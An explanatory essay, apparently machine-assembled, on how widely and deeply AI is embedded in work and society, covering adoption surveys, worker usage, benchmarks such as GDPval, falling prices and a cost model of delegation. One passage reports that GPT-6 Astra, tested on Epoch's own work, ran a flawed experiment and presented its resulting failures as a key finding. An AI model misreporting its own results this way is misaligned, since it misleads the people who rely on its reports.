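# Will AI be woven into most human endeavours, and what does the answer change for safety planning?

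## What does it mean for AI to be woven into most human endeavours?

To embed artificial intelligence (AI) in an activity is to make it part of how that activity ordinarily runs, much as electricity is part of running a factory. Many arguments about the dangers of AI assume that this will happen to most of what people do, from office work to hospitals and government. Some writers state this assumption openly, while others build it into their definitions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, defines systemic risks as those "that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI". It also describes a "passive loss of control", in which broad adoption undermines human control because people rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions.

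Such worries rest on two claims. The first is that AI systems have faults. They make errors, attackers can turn them to other ends, and some may be misaligned, which means they pursue aims that their developers or users did not intend. The second is a forecast about society, that AI will run much of what people rely on. If it does, its faults become faults in hospitals, banks and power grids, and switching it off is no longer an easy remedy, because a hospital that depends on it might stop working too. This forecast combines several developments, and some could happen without the others.

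Four measures help to distinguish the ways AI can be woven into human endeavours. Breadth is the share of people, firms, sectors or tasks with any AI use. Intensity is how much of the work AI does in a given place. Delegated authority is the range of decisions and actions an AI system may take without a person approving each one. Dependence is the degree to which an activity needs AI to continue to an acceptable standard. It varies mainly with the fallback, meaning the staff, skills and equipment that let the work continue if the AI is withdrawn.

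### One hospital, three uses

A hospital might start by using AI to draft letters to patients and their family doctors. Within a year every department might be doing this, giving AI full breadth within the hospital. But letters are a small part of hospital work, and a doctor reads and signs each one, so the hospital hasn't delegated any authority to the software. A wrong dose in a draft does harm only if the doctor misses it. Doctors will miss some, because people tend to trust automated systems too much, which is known as automation bias. If the software fails, doctors can write the letters themselves.

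Figures on how many doctors use AI can hide how modest the use is. A majority told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

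Next the hospital lets AI rank everyone in the emergency department by how likely they are to get worse, with the patients at highest risk at the top of the list. Doctors still choose whom to see, so the hospital hasn't formally delegated that decision. But when there are more patients than doctors, the order of the list strongly affects who is seen first, and someone at the bottom may wait for hours without any person having judged that the wait was safe.

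Hospitals have already had trouble with software of roughly this kind. Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also called *AI as Normal Technology*, trace the failure to one of the tool's inputs, which was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool was therefore partly predicting sepsis from evidence that someone had already spotted it, and that evidence is missing when a warning would be useful.

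Finally, the hospital lets AI order treatment. The software reads the blood results, picks the drug and dose, and sends the order to the pharmacy. A doctor looks only if something seems odd. A system like this is an AI agent, meaning it carries out multi-step tasks, using tools and accounts, with little supervision. The hospital no longer has a human in the loop, a person who reviews and approves each action before it happens, so a bad input that used to cause a false alarm now causes a wrong prescription.

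Dependence on AI need not increase with the authority it is given. The hospital could let AI order antibiotics and still keep enough doctors practised at prescribing them to take over within the hour. It could also become dependent much earlier, when the AI was only drafting letters, if it dismissed its secretaries and took on more patients than its staff could write to without AI.

Staff numbers alone will not show which of these has happened. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. According to the magazine Prospect, it also employs 55% more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. The hospital therefore uses AI widely without having replaced its radiologists, but it would still depend on AI if they could not get through today's scans unaided.

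### From invention to diffusion

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes four stages by which a new AI method comes into wide use. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption rises, and for a sufficiently disruptive technology it may require changes to the structure of firms, social norms and laws. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, credits the economist Joseph Schumpeter with an earlier version of this sequence, in which diffusion comes third, after invention and innovation, and is the stage at which the economic and social benefits appear.

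*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, uses programming as its worked example. The invention is language models, the product is an AI code editor, and early adoption is individuals making simple apps with AI. The example for the last stage, adaptation, is "extreme personalization", which presumably means that people routinely have software made to fit them.

Any of these steps can stall while the one before it advances quickly. In the hospital's case, the language model came first. Somebody then had to build a product that connected to patient records and got drug names right, and the hospital had to decide to buy it. After that, the doctors had to change how they worked, and at some point a court or an insurer will have to settle who is responsible for a bad letter.

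Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they argue that what matters is how many of those people use it, for how long and for what. Their essay cites a finding from August 2024 that 40% of US adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are dated, but they show that a technology can be widely used while taking up little of people's working time.

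Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the sequence that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so individuals, firms and governments have many points at which to intervene. This is true almost by definition for the dangers that come from embedding AI, but it is doubtful as a claim about all dangers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, note that dangerous capabilities can have consequences before anyone deploys them widely.

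Economists have a name for the few technologies that do end up nearly everywhere. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1995, give a general-purpose technology three marks:

- It is pervasive, in that many sectors use it as an input.
- It has inherent potential for technical improvement.
- It brings "innovational complementarities": when the technology improves, research and development in the sectors that use it becomes more productive too.

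The paper's historical candidates are the steam engine and the electric motor, and its candidates from its own time are semiconductors and computers. The complementarities mean that each side's inventions pay off better if the other side is inventing too, but if the two deal only through arm's-length market transactions, neither has enough reason to go first. The result, in the paper's phrase, is "too little, too late" innovation on both sides. So a technology can have all three marks and still spread more slowly than would be good for everybody.

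The marks of a general-purpose technology also concern breadth far more than authority or dependence. Electric motors, for example, are in almost everything but make no decisions. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) goes further, classing AI as both a general-purpose technology and infrastructure, a foundation for other activity like electricity grids and telecommunications. It lists logistics, financial transactions, medical diagnosis and government administration among the things AI already supports. Calling AI infrastructure suggests that people depend on it, but "supports" is too loose a word to establish that, since software that drafts letters can support a hospital without the hospital depending on it.

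General-purpose AI is a model or system that can do many kinds of task, unlike a narrow one such as the sepsis tool. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Either narrow or general-purpose AI can become embedded, and a hospital can come to depend on a narrow tool just as easily as on a frontier model.

### Slow, shallow or confined

Someone who doubts that AI will be woven into most human endeavours might mean that it will spread slowly, that it will spread but not become deeply integrated, or that it will stay confined to a few applications. People often conflate these claims in debates, but each has different consequences for risk.

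If AI spreads slowly, it still reaches nearly everything, but over decades. That postpones the dangers of embedding without removing them. The delay is very useful if people use it to learn, because early accidents happen while few places are exposed, and engineers and regulators can study them before another thousand hospitals adopt AI. But during a slow spread, people may not notice that they are losing the fallback of working without AI, since no one ever decides to abandon it.

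If AI use stays shallow, people use AI everywhere but still make the decisions and could manage without it. Most errors then have to get past a person before they hurt anyone, and withdrawing a faulty system is a nuisance rather than an emergency. Widespread use alone can still cause harm. For example, thousands of doctors reading drafts from the same model may all miss the same plausible mistake. Shallow use can also deepen without any new invention. A short-staffed manager might simply change the software's permissions so that it can order treatment for patients as well as rank them.

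If AI stays confined, most of life goes on much as before, and the remaining danger depends on where AI is used. Confinement to customer service and video games would be reassuring, but confinement to power grids, weapons and AI research might be worse than shallow use across society, because authority and dependence would be very high despite the low breadth. Bengio and colleagues list AI development among the critical sectors, where failure or misuse poses especially serious risks to safety, security or government.

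Narayanan and Kapoor, probably the best-known doubters, hold only some of this. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, but they reject confinement outright, writing in AI as Normal Technology that AI will not become "a niche like crypto that most people can ignore". Their position on depth is mixed. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to take over a great deal of work, but they also expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI. On the four measures, they predict high breadth and high intensity, arriving late, with limits on delegated authority. Their view does not depend on AI progress stalling, and they say that people should neither adopt it because a new model disappoints nor abandon it because of a breakthrough. That is consistent, but it means that testing the view requires evidence about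 how AI is used, since news about capabilities can hardly test it.

That evidence has to match the claim. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. This often-cited figure is evidence against the view that AI would stay confined to specialists, but it doesn't show whether those users could manage without it.

### Capability, diffusion and takeoff

AI forecasters disagree about much else. A report by Sarma and colleagues synthesizes existing forecasts. Language models wrote most of its first draft, and the researchers checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues trace the disputes to three questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mainly mean systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

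The capability question is whether today's methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data, or whether it will take fundamentally new approaches. The diffusion question is how quickly AGI-level capabilities would transform the economy and society once they exist. The takeoff question is how fast AI would keep improving after it matched people on key cognitive tasks, and whether anyone would notice in time to respond.

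Whether AI becomes part of most human endeavours is a question about diffusion, and knowing when AGI will arrive or how fast takeoff will be does not settle it. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because the first is dating a capability and the second its effects. Even in a fast takeoff, capabilities could leap ahead inside a laboratory while work elsewhere continued as usual.

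RAND's diffusion question does not match embedding exactly, because it starts from AGI and concerns speed, whereas embedding is also about depth and began with much weaker systems. Narayanan and Kapoor once listed about 50 applications that predict how people will behave or fare, such as their criminal risk or the likelihood of child maltreatment, so that someone can make decisions about them. Most of these applications used statistical techniques that were decades old. Software can evidently influence decisions about people's lives without being close to the frontier.

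Diffusion may also be the hardest of the three questions to settle bit by bit. When Sarma and colleagues wrote, uptake had been very fast, but economy-wide gains had yet to appear. These facts are equally consistent with a technology that is integrating slowly and with the early years of one that will transform the economy once firms have reorganised around it.

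## How widely and how deeply is AI used now?

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2026 run from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of American firms every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the results kept up to date by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for the survey ending on 4 October. The highest comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports it alongside a figure from Ramp, a company that can see from its customers' spending which of them pay for AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure between the lowest and the highest, from a survey of executives run with the help of central banks.

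| Estimate | Whose use | What counted as use | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | US firms of all sizes that have employees | Any business function in the past two weeks | 21 September to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Ramp, from Benaich | US businesses whose spending Ramp can see | A payment for an AI product during the month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, as reported by senior executives | The firm's current use of AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
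| McKinsey, from Benaich | The organisations of 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

McKinsey's figure is a poor guide to AI use at the ordinary firm. More than a third of its respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and a respondent at a bank with 100,000 staff can truthfully say yes because one team uses AI. Ramp's figure, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes, covers only about 85,000 businesses in Ramp's own transaction data, and they may well be quicker than most to buy software. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nonetheless describes the figure as showing that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI. The figure also misses free tools and AI built into other products, so it may undercount use even among Ramp's own customers.

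### Why the figures for firms disagree

Methods that give large firms more weight produce higher estimates of AI use than a simple count of firms, because most firms are small and large firms use AI more. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that US firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but provide only 27% of jobs, while those with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms and provide 56% of jobs. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six Census surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with between 21% and 24% in every size group below 50.

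Allen compared three American surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, a household survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and executives' answers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms using AI. Allen thought the results probably differed mainly because of who was in each sample and whether the researchers counted firms or workers.

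Later evidence suggests that this explains less than Allen supposed. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues weighted the Bureau's survey responses by employment, which raised the share reporting AI use from 18% to 32%. That closes 14 points of a 60-point gap with the executive survey. The other possible causes Allen lists must account for most of the rest. The Census Bureau originally designed its question to pick up significant use, and firms may still read it that way. About a tenth of respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives may know more, but they may also feel pressure to report that their firm is keeping up.

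The definition of "using AI" is probably the largest of these, as a change to the Census Bureau's survey shows. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks like drafting emails. It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions". Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that this raised the measured rate from about 10% to about 18%. Allen found that the rate rose by 159% for manufacturers, compared with 47% for professional services. This makes sense if factories were using AI for marketing or paperwork but not on the production line. A graph that joins the old series to the new one shows a sudden surge in adoption, but most of that surge comes from the change in the question.

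The second change came on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau, following an executive order, replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and added a note that this was the new name for AI. Willison wondered whether the new language would confuse people. So far it has had no obvious effect. The rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. But the Bureau also changed the examples in the question, adding uses such as pricing and quality control. These might have reminded some businesses of AI they had forgotten, which could be offsetting a drop caused by the new name.

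Between the two changes, the Bureau asked the same question for almost a year, and the share of firms using AI rose by about two fifths, from 17.3% to 24.6%. This is probably the best available evidence of how fast AI use is spreading among American firms, and late in 2025 firms had forecast roughly this kind of growth. Short-term movements in the figures are less reliable. Willison recalls a widely shared chart from September 2025, based on the same survey, that appeared to show large companies' use of AI falling. A year later, on the broader question, their use was clearly rising.

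### Where firms use it

Adoption is highest where people work mainly with text, numbers and code. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports that 39.7% of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, based on the survey ending on 3 May 2026. In retail the figure was around 14%. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports from the Bureau's national data that agriculture, transport and construction also lag. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, between 50% and 60% used AI at the turn of the year.

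AI use in health care is slightly above the national average. In Kent Applied's table, the rate for health care and social assistance was 27.6% in early October, but nursing and residential homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Health care ranks lower in Ramp's payment data, behind manufacturing and retail, possibly because health providers often get AI inside other software, which Ramp would not record as an AI purchase.

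Most firms that use AI use it in only a few parts of the business. The Census Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, followed by business strategy and IT. Two thirds of adopters used AI only to augment tasks. Tabarrok, working from the same survey, notes that 64% of adopters had changed nothing about the business to use AI, while 15% had built new workflows and 15% had trained existing staff. The 18% can include a firm where only one employee uses a chatbot subscription.

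Bonney and colleagues found some firms whose workers used AI although the firm hadn't formally adopted it, and others that had adopted AI but whose workers didn't use it for their tasks. Counting the firms that have adopted AI therefore misses employees' use in some firms and overstates it in others.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test, using the annual reports that America's largest listed companies must file with the financial regulator. These reports should contain less hype than press releases because the law forbids materially false statements in them. The researchers extracted every paragraph about AI and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI "deeply embedded across business functions and operations"). They then checked the scores by hand.

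For 2025, 11% of companies scored a 5 and another 10% scored a 4, meaning that they had AI in production and expected financial results from it. Together, the two groups made up 5% of companies in 2022. About two thirds of the companies in these groups were technology firms. This score is a better measure of how embedded AI is than any survey that asks only whether a firm uses it, and it gives a much lower number than the surveys do for large companies. But companies write these reports for investors, so a utility that ran its control room with AI could get a low score if it didn't consider this important to its share price.

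### How much of the work

Surveys of workers agree with each other much more closely than surveys of firms do, if they cover the same period. In March 2026, 55% of US workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). But 30% of them hadn't used it in the past week, and 24% had used it every day. So about 39% of all workers had used AI in the past week, and about 13% had used it daily.

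Other surveys match both figures almost exactly. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of American workers used generative AI at work each week in the second quarter of 2026, based on the Real-Time Population Survey, the household survey that Allen used. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports that Gallup polled 23,717 American employees in February and found that 13% used AI daily.

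In the Real-Time Population Survey, workers used generative AI during only 6.3% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024. Those who had used it that week did so for about a sixth of their working hours, though they may still have done most of the work themselves during that time. Workers estimated that AI saved 2.2% of all working hours, or a little under an hour per 40-hour week, averaged over all workers.

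Executives seem to use AI less. Over two thirds of those Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it in a normal week, but average use was only 1.5 hours. Most were chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers, so the survey is weak evidence of how much their staff use it. An OpenAI study of its business customers found that people early in their careers send many more messages to ChatGPT than their seniors.

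*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) has the advantage of recording what people did rather than what they remembered. It covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that organisations buy and manage for their staff. Between June 2025 and March 2026, total output, measured in tokens (the small chunks of text that a language model produces), rose about sevenfold. Among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025, output rose almost fourfold, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers using it more.

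Token use among OpenAI's established customers rose fourfold in nine months, far faster than anything in the worker surveys. The surveys cover all workers, including those whose employers have bought no AI, while OpenAI's customers tend to be large firms that spend heavily on research. Tokens are also a loose measure of work, because the count goes up when a chatbot gives longer answers to the same questions. But a fourfold rise is hard to explain by longer answers alone. It suggests that a firm's use of AI can intensify quickly long after the firm is first counted as an adopter, and surveys that only count adopters would miss that growth.

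### Effects on jobs and productivity

So far, few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. In the Census survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.0% said their use of AI had reduced employment over the previous six months and 2.3% said AI had increased it. Tabarrok points out that the answers were nearly the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, and that weighting them by employment makes little difference. When Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about AI's effects over three years, more than 90% reported none on employment and 89% reported none on sales per employee.

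These answers cover only how a firm's use of AI affected its own staff. If a company starts translating documents with a chatbot instead of sending them to a translation agency, the agency may cut jobs without using AI. Neither business would report that its use of AI had led it to cut jobs.

There are also signs that deeper use has different effects. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report cutting jobs. After accounting for both factors, they found no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for their tasks. This is a correlation, and firms planning to cut jobs may be keener on AI to begin with. Still, the small effects so far come mostly from shallow use, so they are weak evidence about what deep use would do.

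Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that the number of software developers employed in the US rose by 8.5% in 2025, to a record of about 2.2 million. In March 2026 it was about 4% higher than a year before. One might have expected software development to lose jobs first, since AI writes a lot of code. Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, suggests that organisations want more software as it gets cheaper. That is plausible, but the slower growth in 2026 is also consistent with AI starting to reduce hiring.

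The evidence on productivity is no stronger. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between a large company's use of AI and its revenue per employee. In McKinsey's survey, only 37% of respondents credited AI with some improvement in earnings. Executives may see no gain from the time workers say they save because a saving of about 2% would be easy to miss among a firm's ordinary ups and downs. Workers may also overestimate the time they save, or spend it on something that doesn't raise sales.

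### The rest of the world

Almost all of this evidence is American. The broadest international figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during each quarter. It bases its estimates on anonymised usage data that it collects through its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. According to a report on the release by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), the worldwide share was 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, one percentage point higher than in the first. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share at 73.3%, followed by Singapore at 64.3%. Thailand's was 13.4%.

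In *微软报告* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives average AI adoption rates of 28.8% for the global North and 16.2% for the global South. The report says the gap is widening. It has grown by about half a percentage point since the previous quarter, though the ratio between the two rates has hardly changed. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* explains that weak electricity supplies, internet connections, data and skills hold back adoption in poorer regions.

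Microsoft's estimates may well be too low. They put the United States at 33.0%, in 21st place, whereas half of American adults told pollsters in March that they had used AI in the previous week. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), which republishes the Microsoft data, notes that they cover only certain websites and apps and leave out AI features inside other software. It also says that data are limited for Russia, Iran and parts of China. A serious undercount in China alone could noticeably lower the world figure. The rankings are probably more useful than the levels, but they too depend on adjustments that nobody outside Microsoft can easily check.

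### Life outside work

Americans use AI about as much outside work as at work. In Allen's data from November 2025, about half of Americans used generative AI outside their jobs, while 41% of workers used it in them. In March 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked 2,021 people about work and personal use together. Half had used AI in the past week (Allwork.Space, *Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week*, 2026). Of the employed people who used AI, 51% used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks.

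People use AI most often to look things up. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that in a Census household survey from June 2025, 35% of respondents said they used AI to find information, but only 14% said they trusted what it found. The survey also covered brainstorming and schoolwork. It is more than a year old, and AI use has been growing quickly, so these figures may be out of date.

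A single figure for personal use also combines very different ways of relying on AI. A man who asked a chatbot for a recipe last week counts the same as a student who no longer writes essays without one, a widow who talks to an AI companion every evening, or someone whose personal agent reads their email and pays their bills. The student and the widow may depend heavily on AI while giving it no authority, whereas the agent's owner has given it a lot of authority but might manage well without it. To understand the risks of embedding AI in private life, we would need to know how many people use it in each of these ways.

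### Delegated authority and dependence

Surveys and usage records can measure the breadth and intensity of AI use. Delegated authority is harder to measure, because workers who answer a survey may not know what a system is allowed to do on its own.

The closest thing to a measurement is Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), which surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July. One in five said that AI now handled all or almost all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Handing this much work to AI was still unusual for any particular task. Among people who design computer systems or software, 10% said AI did all or nearly all of that work, and the figure was below 7% for each of the other nine tasks in the survey.

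The same workers said they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid 5%. This could mean that the outputs were good, or that people weren't checking them carefully because of automation bias. In either case, the worker kept the formal right to reject the output, so giving AI a task that once went to a colleague does not necessarily give it the authority to approve the result.

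OpenAI's records contain millions of messages but add little on this point. Nearly all the output that Chatterji and colleagues measured came from ordinary ChatGPT use, not from agents, and their data end in March 2026. The data can show that a company's staff are asking for far more text, but not whether that text leads to actions that no person decided on.

The Census Bureau's household survey included a question that comes close to measuring dependence on AI. It asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one hour, 31% said one or two, and 15% said more than four. 10% said AI had saved them no time, and 3% said it had made their work take longer. These answers suggest that most users could get the same work done without AI by working at most two more hours a week.

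But they were imagining a week without AI in which their skills, colleagues and workload stayed the same. If a firm later hires juniors who have never done the job unaided, or promises customers a turnaround time it can meet only with AI, each employee might still answer "an hour or two" even though the firm as a whole could no longer fall back on working without AI.

The large share of adopters that changed nothing in order to use AI is somewhat reassuring, since a firm that hasn't reorganised around AI can probably stop using it. However, that evidence dates from last winter and describes firms in general, most of them small, so it doesn't show whether a particular power company or payments network could run without AI. In September 2026 the Census Bureau was seeking comments on new questions about AI's economic effects, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded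 Business Survey* (2026). A question about how long a business could carry on without AI would be a useful addition.

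## Why expect AI to spread into nearly everything?

People who expect AI to spread much further and deeper than it has so far usually give several reasons. A single model can attempt many kinds of work, its price is falling, and people can use it on phones and computers they already own. Competitors may push each other into using it, capable AI could install itself, and AI companies may earn most by selling to the whole economy. There is good evidence for some of these reasons and very little for others.

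### The range of a single model

Most machines that replace labour replace only one kind. Cash machines didn't put all bank tellers out of work, because the tellers could move to other tasks. In *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours imagines a cash machine that could also run the bank's IT systems, contribute to its strategy and advise its customers. It is hard to see why a bank with such a machine would keep its staff. On this view, AI is different because it could replace flexible human labour in general.

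Economists usually measure this range as exposure. The method for language models comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, in which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks officially listed for American occupations. The raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. About 15% of tasks passed with a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% passed if the raters also counted software that someone might build on top of one. These are judgements about what AI could speed up, as nobody timed the tasks, and a task that takes half as long still needs a person.

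OpenAI's GDPval benchmark comes closer to a test. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals averaging 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks, covering 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. A typical task took an expert about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons, and in updated results the top model reached roughly 74%.

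More recent scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, and Claude Opus 5.5 tops its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with an Elo rating of 1866. Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, rank models against one another and don't show the share of tasks on which they match a professional.

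GDPval also favours AI in two ways. Patwardhan and colleagues chose only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks were digital, and they gave the models complete instructions, whereas real work often starts with a vague request. When they cut the instructions to about 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on their own work at Epoch AI and held it to the standard they expect of staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, which wasn't enough for Epoch to accept the work without revision. GPT-6 Astra ran one experiment with a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The researchers had dropped basic chart-making from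 the test because AI could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these two newer models and four others also fell short of the employee standard.

Freelance projects show a similar gap, but it is narrowing. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real project well enough for a paying client. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent did this for 2.5% of projects when the index launched, and that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

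So the claim about range holds in the sense that one model can attempt most computer work, though it can't yet finish most of it alone. Attempting the work is enough for AI to spread across many fields, because an architect or an accountant can use a draft that is two thirds right.

### The falling price

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies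 can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

Other methods give a much slower fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the list price per token for models of equal capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, whereas a 13-fold fall is about 92% a year. Much of the difference is probably because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a score, so one very cheap model is enough to lower their price estimate, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Zhu's data on the price of a completed task didn't establish any fall, but they covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so they couldn't test the 13-fold figure.

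The prices buyers pay have fallen less than either figure might suggest. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the price of a given capability fell by 71% a year, but the average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17%. Buyers seem to have taken most of the gain as better models. AI companies have also been making large losses, so some of the fall may be a subsidy from investors, as a reader objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article.

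The newest models can even cost more than the ones before them. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put its list price at 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But less than three months later, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Matching an earlier model's ability reliably gets cheaper, which helps AI spread to tasks that earlier models can already do but does little for tasks that need the best model available.

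### When handing over a task pays

The price of the model is only part of what a firm has to consider. Someone has to check the output, and some mistakes will get through anyway. In its simplest form, the calculation favours AI when:

model cost + checking cost + (AI error rate × cost of an error) < wage + (human error rate × cost of an error)

Suppose a person does a task for $40 and gets it wrong 1% of the time. An AI model costs $1, checking its work costs $10, and 2% of the results are still wrong after the check. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows the expected total cost of each option, and of a better AI system with an error rate of 0.5%.

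| Cost of one error | Person (1% errors) | AI (2% errors) | AI (0.5% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $45 | $21 | $13.50 |
| $2,900 | $69 | $69 | $25.50 |
| $50,000 | $540 | $1,011 | $261 |

When an error costs $500, AI is far cheaper overall, despite making twice as many mistakes. When an error costs $50,000, AI is far more expensive, but it becomes the cheaper option again if its error rate falls to 0.5%. With the original error rates, the two options break even when an error costs $2,900.

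Making the model free would raise the break-even point only to $3,000, because the $1 it costs is not the main expense. A 13-fold fall in price therefore matters much less here than a modest fall in the error rate. Price cuts matter more for expensive models. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per benchmark task. Replacing the $1 with that figure raises the AI's total for the $500 case to $46.54, which makes the person slightly cheaper unless the better model also makes fewer mistakes.

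The calculation also shows how AI could gain delegated authority without anyone planning it. Suppose 4% of results would be wrong without the check, and the check catches half of those mistakes. It then prevents an error in 2% of cases, so paying $10 per check saves money only if an error costs more than $500. When errors cost less than that, a firm trying to save money would let the AI act unchecked.

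Adoption also depends on who pays for mistakes. If a $50,000 error costs a firm only $2,000 because its customers bear the rest, the firm will choose AI at $51 per task over a person at $60. When customers' losses are included, AI costs $471 more per task than a person.

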